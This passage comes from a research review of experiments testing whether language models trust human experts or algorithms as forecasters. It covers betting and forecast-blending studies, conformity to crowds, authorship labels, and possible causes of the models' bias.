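Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell which of them mattered. But the earlier study shows that seeing two sets of results, one of them from a human expert, isn't enough to make a model favour the algorithm. On recidivism, GPT-3.5 chose the algorithm over the probation officer only 11% of the time, averaged over the group that saw the algorithm alone and the group that saw both forecasters. Even if all of those choices came from the group that saw both, that group chose the algorithm at most 22% of the time.

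Deference to the person who built the algorithm isn't enough to explain the preference either. The student prompt in the earlier study opened almost exactly as the later bets did, with "statistical model" in place of "algorithm", yet GPT-3.5 often rejected the statistical model.

### Blending two forecasts instead of choosing one

A bet forces a model to back one side completely, but in *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) let GPT-4 mix two forecasts in any proportion. In each round, GPT-4 saw two new forecasts, along with the true value from the previous round and how well each source had done in that previous round. It then gave its own forecast and rated how much it trusted each source. The labels either identified a source as a human or a machine-learning algorithm, or gave no information about it. Each arrangement ran for 200 rounds, with the sources in both orders.

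The researchers worked out how much weight each source received from how close GPT-4's answer was to it:

weight of source A = distance from B to the answer ÷ (distance from A to the answer + distance from B to the answer).

If a human forecasts 100, an algorithm forecasts 120 and GPT-4 answers 115, the human's weight is 5/(15 + 5), or 25%, and the algorithm's is 75%.

When both sources had similarly large errors, a source labelled human received 1.52 points less weight out of 100 than an unlabelled one. A source labelled as an algorithm received 0.19 points less, which is indistinguishable from zero. The human label therefore reduced the weight by about 1.3 points more than the algorithm label did. With smaller errors, the reductions were 1.23 points for the human label and 0.18 for the algorithm label.

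These effects are small. The paper's text gives a p-value below 0.01 for the 1.52-point penalty, but the reported standard error of 0.73 implies about 0.04. However, the average may understate the preference because it includes pairs with the same label, which can't reveal one. The two weights in a pair always add up to 100, so two human forecasters average exactly 50 even if GPT-4 prefers algorithms.

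According to the abstract, GPT-4 also penalised human errors "more severely than algorithmic errors". The paper's regression doesn't support this.

| Label | Weight after a perfect round | Weight lost per unit of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 0.226 |
| Human | 59.7 | 0.289 |
| Algorithm | 61.5 | 0.301 |

These totals are sums of the published coefficients. Compared with an unlabelled source, a human lost an extra 0.063 points of weight per unit of error and an algorithm an extra 0.075. GPT-4 may have reduced the algorithm's weight slightly more for its errors, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The algorithm still received more weight because it started about 1.8 points higher. GPT-4 therefore showed a preference for the label, not a reversal of the pattern Dietvorst and colleagues saw in people, who lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after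 seeing mistakes.

Feng and colleagues also tested pairs in which one source made larger errors than the other. The human penalty was 1.57 points when the source with the larger errors came first and 2.54 when it came second, while the algorithm label again made almost no difference. (A third result for these pairs matches the figures for small errors to the last digit, so it looks like a copying mistake.)

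They argue that GPT-4's trust ratings didn't reflect how it used the forecasts. That was true when errors were large, since the human label had no significant effect on the ratings. When errors were small, the label lowered the ratings by 2.36 points, so the ratings showed the same preference as the weights. They also propose that calling the human an expert would reduce the bias, but report no figures for that label.

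### Following a crowd with no track record

Two experiments from 2026 left out track records and told models only what others had answered. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj gave four models yes-or-no questions, along with the unanimous answer of up to nine friends, experts or other language models. The crowd was right half the time, so its answer did not help identify the correct one. The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as a crowd of nine.

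| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps (StrategyQA) | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement (ETHICS) | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have given some of these wrong answers anyway. On reading comprehension, they got 10% to 12% of questions wrong with no crowd, so a crowd of nine language models added only about 5 percentage points of error, and a crowd of nine experts added about 25.

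The experts' advantage came from their expertise, not from being human. Nine friends and nine language models differed in influence by at most 2 percentage points on each of the three sets of questions.

The same was true when one human disagreed with one language model, which is closer to the choice in the bets. When models changed their answer on reading comprehension, they sided with an expert 91% of the time but with a friend only 40% of the time. However, they rarely changed their answers. When an expert was involved, they did so in about 7% of trials (roughly 170 of 2,400).

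Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, also removed expertise from the comparison. They tested 12 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters on questions that each model had already answered correctly on its own. The model then saw seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. The prompt described the model as an AI assistant and labelled each of the other participants "AI assistant" or "human participant".

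| Who gave the wrong answer | Model followed, answering at once | Model followed, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Seven AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Seven humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Seven participants with no label | 13.3% | 6.7% |

When models answered without explaining their reasoning first, they followed the AI assistants significantly more often than the unlabelled participants. They followed the humans slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. When the prompt asked them to explain their reasoning first, neither label made a significant difference.

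This may be a preference for whoever the model has been told it resembles, rather than for AI in particular. Soffer and colleagues also assigned models to a meaningless "Group Blue". The models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.4% of the time and one from Group Green only 4.2% of the time, a much wider gap than the one between AI assistants and humans. The betting prompt never tells a model that it and the algorithm are on the same side, so the model would have to make that association itself for the same preference to affect its bets.

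Credentials mattered more than whether the participants were AI or human. In a version where all the participants were AI systems and the prompt included no information about the tested model's own standing, models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when it had a safety credential and 6.2% of the time when it didn't.

### Judging text by its label

In other experiments, models judged writing that was labeled as human or AI work. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 AI models compared literary passages and chose the AI-written one 64.1% of the time when it was falsely labeled as human. People given the same false labels chose it 61.5% of the time, compared with 47.8% when the labels were correct. Chu and Huang cite a similar finding by Sun and colleagues that language models trusted identical text more when it was labeled as human-written.

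By contrast, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged comments containing logical fallacies in much the same way whether the comments were labelled as human, AI or a mixture of the two. The labels had more effect on the 505 people who judged the comments. One possible reason the labels affected models less here than in judgements of literary merit is that a model can find a fallacy in the text itself.

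### Which differences could explain the opposite results?

The table compares the experiments that set a human source against an algorithm or an AI. The betting shares come from the regressions described earlier.

| Experiment | Track record shown | Human presented as | Result | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, 2024 (Bo and colleagues) | No | Expert | Human rated 5 to 31 points higher | Human |
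| Stated trust, 2026 (Bo and colleagues) | No | Expert | Average gap near zero, algorithm rated higher more often | Algorithm, slightly |
| 2024 forerunner (Bo and colleagues) | In some groups | Expert | 47% chose the algorithm after seeing its forecasts | Varied by task |
| 2024 forerunner (Bo and colleagues) | In some groups | College student | 78% chose the algorithm after seeing its forecasts | Algorithm |
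| Bets, 2024 (Bo and colleagues) | Yes | Expert | 64% to 73% of bets on the algorithm | Algorithm |
| Bets, 2026 (Bo and colleagues) | Yes | Expert | About 52% of bets on the algorithm | Close to neither |
| Blended forecasts (Feng and colleagues) | Last round only | Human | About 1.3 points less weight for the human label | Algorithm, slightly |
| Crowd of nine (*Who Do LLMs Trust?*) | No | Experts | 36.5% followed wrong experts, 16.0% wrong language models | Human |
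| Crowd of nine (*Who Do LLMs Trust?*) | No | Friends | Within 2 points of language models | Neither |
| Crowd of seven (Soffer and colleagues) | No | Participants | 11.8% followed wrong humans, 17.4% wrong AI assistants | AI |

Expertise is the explanation with the best evidence, because several of these studies changed only the title. Experts were favored over college students in the forerunner and over friends in the crowd experiment, and a matching title also raised the algorithm's ratings. Expertise can explain why the two crowd experiments had opposite results, since one used human experts and the other used humans with no stated expertise.

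It can't account for the 2024 bets, in which only the human had a professional title.

A visible track record may make titles matter less. That could explain why the models didn't favour the expert when betting in 2024, despite their stated trust, but not why they favoured the algorithm. A model that ignored titles and followed the records would have favoured neither side. In the earlier study's recidivism task, a model also sided with the expert when it could see both sets of results.

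Differences in what the human's opponent was called also complicate comparisons. The opponent was an "algorithm" in the bets, a "statistical model" in the earlier study and other language models in the crowd experiments. Models rated "LLM agents" lower than "algorithms", so the experts in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* may have faced less favored opponents than the cardiologist did.

The results also depend on the age of the model. In 2026, Bo and colleagues asked newer models the same questions about trust, with the same records, titles and names, and the preference for humans disappeared. Any comparison between a 2024 result and a 2026 one therefore mixes the effect of the question with the effect of the model.

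A model also has something to lose when it bets, but not when it gives a rating. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how much this matters by having models share ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider, using arbitrary groups with names like Blue and Gold. When GPT-4.1 mini couldn't keep any points, the group label alone gave its own side a 6.2-point advantage. The advantage fell to 1.8 points when the model could keep some. Having something to lose might likewise make a bet less biased than a rating, but it wouldn't turn a preference for humans into a preference for algorithms.

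Chen also tested cases where a label and a record conflict: the member of the model's own group had been stingy in the past and the outsider generous. Of 15 OpenAI models, 11 favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

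## Why would a model bet against the record it has just been shown?

No experiment has established why the 2024 models so often bet on the algorithm when it was less accurate than the human. The evidence best fits an explanation in which models that had to answer immediately made poor use of the record, and a preference unrelated to the record then tipped many of their bets towards the algorithm. Nobody has shown where that preference came from.

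The four main explanations predict different things, although more than one could be true of the same model.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model loses count of who was right | Wrong bets on weak humans and weak algorithms alike |
| It believes that algorithms beat experts | Almost no bets on a weak human, and more stated trust in algorithms |
| It answers before working through the rows | Far fewer wrong bets when it can reason first |
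| Its training favours algorithms | A preference that appears or grows with that training |

### Did the models lose count?

If a model's only problem were miscounting, it would bet on weaker humans as often as on weaker algorithms. Llama 3.1 8B came close, since it chose more or less at random. But the smaller models of 2024 as a group bet wrong 69% of the time when the human was stronger and 22% of the time when the algorithm was. Miscounting can't produce that difference by itself, though it could lead a model to rely mostly on a preference.

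Llama 3.1 8B also failed at a related task in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), where models compared a source's reports with a verified record of results and judged whether the source was honest. To check that each model understood the task, the researchers printed the answer in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B still got only 62% of one type of question right and 78% of another, below the 90% they had required in advance.

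Larger and newer models can tell from such records which forecaster is better. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of 20 weekly river forecasts by two people in a fictional village. One was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which matches the 90% and 50% accuracy in the bets. The log is twice as long as the betting record, so the odds that the first forecaster is really better are about 300 to 1 instead of 30 to 1. When asked which forecaster to consult, all six models named the better one in 96% to 100% of trials.

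Most of the models could also report the score. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B put the better forecaster's total at 18 on average. GPT-5's average was 14.25, but it still chose the right forecaster nearly every time, so a model doesn't need an exact tally to choose well.

This doesn't show that the 2024 models could count, because Guan didn't test them. Guan also let the models reason briefly before answering, and both forecasters were human, so a preference for algorithms could not have affected the answers.

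### How strong would a belief in algorithms have to be?

Perhaps the models read the record correctly but started with a strong prior that algorithms beat experts. The prior odds would have to be 30 to 1 in the algorithm's favour to cancel out the expert's better record. That is as if the model had already been shown ten other cases in which the algorithm got nine right and the expert five, so that each had 14 out of 20 overall.

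Such a belief would be hard to justify from the 2015 admissions study, where the algorithm's forecasts earned money only slightly more often than people's (about 18% of the time, compared with 14%).

A strong belief also fails to explain the bets on weak humans. Suppose the smaller 2024 models took full account of the record and bet in proportion to their confidence:

- They bet on the weaker algorithm 69% of the time, so their final odds in its favour were about 2.2 to 1.
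- The record had counted against the algorithm by 30 to 1, so they must have started with odds of about 66 to 1 in its favour.
- When the record favoured the algorithm instead, the final odds would have been about 2,000 to 1. They would have bet on the weaker human about once in 2,000 trials.

In fact they did so in 22% of trials. A much weaker belief fits that rate better, as long as the record also had much less influence than it should have.

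The earlier lean and discrimination figures allow a rough estimate of this. If a model bets in proportion to its confidence, its lean is the natural logarithm of its starting odds. If it also takes full account of the record, its discrimination should be the natural logarithm of 30, or about 3.4. The table gives this report's calculation for each group.

| Models | Starting odds in favour of the algorithm | Weight given to the record |
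|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 2.8 to 1 | 7% of what it deserved |
| Larger, 2024 | 3.7 to 1 | 60% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 2.1 to 1 | 99% |
| Larger, 2026 | 2.9 to 1 | 128% |

These figures don't measure what any model believed, because a model could always bet on whichever predictor it thinks more likely to be right, however slight the difference, and a low temperature also makes its choices more one-sided. These effects can push a figure above 100%. Comparing the groups is still informative, since their starting odds are similar and the big difference is in how much the record counted.

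Stated trust doesn't support the belief explanation either. Llama 3 70B stated the strongest preference for humans in 2024, yet it favoured the algorithm on all six betting tasks. By January 2026 the trust ratings had moved towards algorithms, while the bets had become almost evenly split. If the ratings measured a belief about accuracy, they should have moved with the bets.

One possible reply is that trust involves more than accuracy. A model might rate a doctor higher than an algorithm because a doctor can take responsibility for a mistake, and still predict that the algorithm will make better forecasts. The trust question was broad enough to allow that reading.

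### Can a model identify the reliable source and still not act on it?

Several experiments have asked models about a source's reliability separately from asking them to use it. In some histories in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, the source reported the opposite of every result. The researchers asked about the source's honesty in one prompt. In another, identical up to the final question, they asked which of two new options would pay. The source had also reported on the new options.

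When a source always reverses the truth, the right choice is the option it labels the loser. Qwen models often identified the reversal, but on the histories where they did, they still picked the option labelled the winner more than 80% of the time.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar gap in a game where a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The models identified the best option to try in their written reasoning 89% of the time, but often did not choose it.

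Strong models have this problem too. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) paired each decision an AI agent made with separate factual questions about the same situation. Every strong system tested, including one that reasons before answering, erred most often by choosing the wrong action despite getting the facts right. Sometimes the system failed to combine the facts, and sometimes it chose based on an irrelevant cue. The word "algorithm" could have been such a cue in the bets.

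Making models larger may not close this gap. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* cites a 2023 finding by Press and colleagues that models often answer every part of a problem correctly but get the whole problem wrong. Larger models improved faster on the parts than on the whole, so the gap between the two didn't shrink.

Any of this could have happened in the bets, because Bo and colleagues never asked the models which predictor had the better record.

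#### When the prompt states the accuracy

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, stated the source's accuracy, so the models did not have to work it out by counting. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, answered multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt also described a predictor that is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and it included the predictor's choice, such as option D.

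Bayes' rule gives the correct response to seeing the predictor pick D. The predictor picks D with probability r if D is right and (1 − r)/3 if D is wrong. A reader should therefore multiply the odds on D by the ratio of these probabilities, 3r/(1 − r), which shifts the log-odds by the logarithm of that ratio.

A predictor with an accuracy of 25% is no better than chance, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds should stay the same. At 5%, the multiplier is 0.15/0.95, or 0.158, so a model that had given D a 50% chance should lower it to about 14%. At 0%, D is certainly wrong and the model should never choose it.

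The table compares these correct shifts with the average shifts that Guo and colleagues measured.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift in log-odds | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

Without a hint, Qwen and Gemma each chose the option that the hint would name about 49% of the time. When a source that is never right named it, Qwen chose it 79% of the time and Gemma 73%. Both models moved towards whatever option the source named, and the source's stated accuracy changed this only a little. As stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the shift towards the named option should increase by 5.89 in log-odds. It increased by 1.46 for Qwen, about a quarter of the correct amount, and by 0.40 for Gemma, about 7%.

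The models could respond to a hint against an option. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* D, the log-odds of choosing D fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. But they did not treat a source's low accuracy as a reason to avoid the option that source named.

So even a model with exact information about a source's accuracy may not use it. Both models made this error even though they reasoned before answering. But they are much smaller than any model of known size in the bets, and the third model in the study, SmolLM3 3B, didn't take the accuracy test. Following one source's hint is also different from choosing between two sources.

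#### Misjudging a source or ignoring the judgement

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of failure with real news sites. Thirteen models, including GPT-5, first answered a numerical question, such as what share of Americans held some opinion in a given year. The prompt then gave a different number, attributed it to a news site and asked again. A sensible model should change its answer more when the site is more reliable.

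The models hardly took a site's reliability into account. The correlation between reliability and how far a model moved was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence, but that was still small.

In another version, the models rated each site's reliability before answering again. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores, so they had some idea of which sites to trust. How far they moved had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. They therefore misjudged sites and also made only partial use of their own judgements. (A perfect correlation isn't a fair target, because a model that is sure of its first answer should move little whatever the source.)

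In matched comparisons, larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at taking account of the source. In the bets, however, larger models did better. One likely reason is that better reasoning helps more with the bets, where the prompt contains all the evidence about each predictor, than with judging a news site's reliability, which a model must have learned in training.

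#### Knowing the odds and choosing the wrong action

A model that judges a partner correctly still has to work out what to do. In one of Chu and Huang's 324 scenarios, a model assigns three jobs in turn: a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a final job of type X. It can give each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds.

The partner is either good or weak at each type of job. It has a 90% chance of success at a job if it is good at that type and a 30% chance if it is weak. It starts with a 70% chance of being good at X. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting its ability at X, with good and weak equally likely. A failure on the last job costs 12, and a backup for that job costs 3.5.

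Suppose the first job succeeds:

- The chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%, which is (0.7 × 0.9)/(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3).
- The software change lowers it to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50%, or 72.5%.
- The partner's chance of success on the last job is 0.725 × 90% + 0.275 × 30%, or 73.5%.
- The expected cost of failure is 12 × 26.5%, or 3.18. This is less than 3.5, so the model should use the partner.

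If the first job fails, the same steps give a 51% chance of success and an expected cost of 5.88, so the model should buy the backup.

The result of the second job is irrelevant to the third, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X. A model that bought the backup after the partner failed at Y would be responding to evidence, but it would pay 3.5 to avoid an expected cost of 3.18.

Chu and Huang found real errors of this general kind. In the contract scenario described earlier, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol rightly changed its choice based on how the partner had performed, but picked at least one wrong contract.

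Another test, on 24 of the scenarios, gave the models the exact probabilities that the partner was good or weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four but made three new ones. If the models' only problem had been judging the partner, this information should have removed errors without adding any.

The models' overall scores can't isolate the effect of size, because the seven models come from five developers and several generations, and no two are a smaller and a larger version of the same model. The two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, differ in generation as well as size. The newer GPT-6 Luna scored 91.0%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 99.0%.

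### Would the models have done better with time to think?

The betting prompt left no room to write out a count before choosing, which may have hurt the 2024 models.

Zhou, Song and colleagues found in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) that small models use a record better if they assess it first. Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answered programming questions with the help of two other AI agents. The prompt included five earlier rounds, in which one agent was always right and the other always wrong. When the models read everything at once and saw only the agents' final answers, Qwen got 50.0% of the questions right and Llama 37.8%.

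The researchers then split the task into two steps. The models first saw only the earlier rounds and wrote an assessment of each agent. They then received these assessments instead of the earlier rounds, along with the new question and the agents' answers. Accuracy rose to 75.7% for Qwen and 63.5% for Llama, without extra training.

Training the models to give correct answers didn't teach them to use the record. Zhou and colleagues tested this by swapping the agents' behaviour, so that the agent with the perfect record now gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record would have followed it and failed. On maths questions where the agents also showed their reasoning, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, and Llama's from 86.5% to 83.8%. The models were mostly judging the new answers themselves. (The percentages fit a test set of just 37 questions, so these drops amount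 to two questions and one.)

That strategy is sensible when a model can check an answer, but it doesn't help in the bets, where the record is the only evidence. The betting record is also easier to use because it lists the actual outcomes, whereas these models had to work out who had been right in the earlier rounds.

The 2024 models would probably have made fewer wrong bets if they had been allowed to assess the record before betting. It is less clear that reasoning explains the improvement by January 2026, because the newer models were also trained differently and Bo and colleagues didn't test the effects of reasoning and training separately.

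The published average limits how much reasoning can explain. Of the three smaller models in 2026, only Llama 4 Scout has no separate reasoning mode. Together, the three bet wrong about 7% of the time when the human was stronger. If each placed a third of those bets, Scout can't have been wrong more than about 20% of the time, even if the other two were never wrong.

That limit is rough because the 7% describes a typical task. But it is so far below the 69% in 2024 that newer training or Scout's greater size probably explains part of the improvement.

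### Where could a preference for algorithms come from?

The 2024 models' poor use of the record explains why they made so many wrong bets, but not why most of those bets were on the algorithm.

The words "algorithm" and "cardiologist" may have changed how much weight the models gave the same record. Guan found a similar effect by changing how the better of two forecasters claimed to make predictions, while keeping the log the same. In some prompts, the forecaster claimed to read a marked post in the river, and in others to receive word from a river spirit. The models then rated the likelihood of claims such as that conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. They gave these claims more credence when the better forecaster endorsed them than when the worse one did, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the better forecaster credited a spirit. For GPT-5, an advantage of 11.5 points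 out of 100 became a disadvantage of 4.7.

The models may have had good reason to do this, because a record of river forecasts isn't direct evidence about fevers. In the bets, the next case is the same kind as the ten in the record, so a predictor's job title should matter much less.

Bo and colleagues also speculate that text hostile to algorithms could have lowered the trust ratings, while training models to use software tools could have pushed their choices towards algorithms. This would explain why the 2024 ratings favoured humans but the bets favoured algorithms. They suggest that stated trust in algorithms later rose because of both better reasoning and newer training text, since public opinion of AI has become more favourable.

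A small experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how training could create a preference for a source regardless of its reliability. They built a miniature language model that answered artificial questions using hints from two sources, one informative and the other useless. They then rewarded it equally for following either source, with a penalty if its behaviour changed too much.

Ideally, this training raises the log-odds of following a hint by the size of the reward divided by the weight of the penalty. Here that was 1/0.6, or 1.67, which multiplies the odds by about five. After training, the model followed even the useless source to a substantial degree, though it still followed the informative one more.

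Training for tool use could have a similar effect if it rewards a model for accepting a tool's output without checking how reliable the tool is. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted wrong calculations more readily from a tool than from a user, which is consistent with this. But nobody has tested whether such training changes the bets, and a model may not treat an algorithm described in a prompt the way it treats a tool it can run.

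The 2026 results don't settle whether training models to use tools explains their preference for algorithms. Developers have put more effort into that training since 2024, yet the newer models bet on weaker algorithms far less often, which seems to count against the explanation. But the 2026 estimates of the preference itself are too imprecise to tell whether it has weakened.
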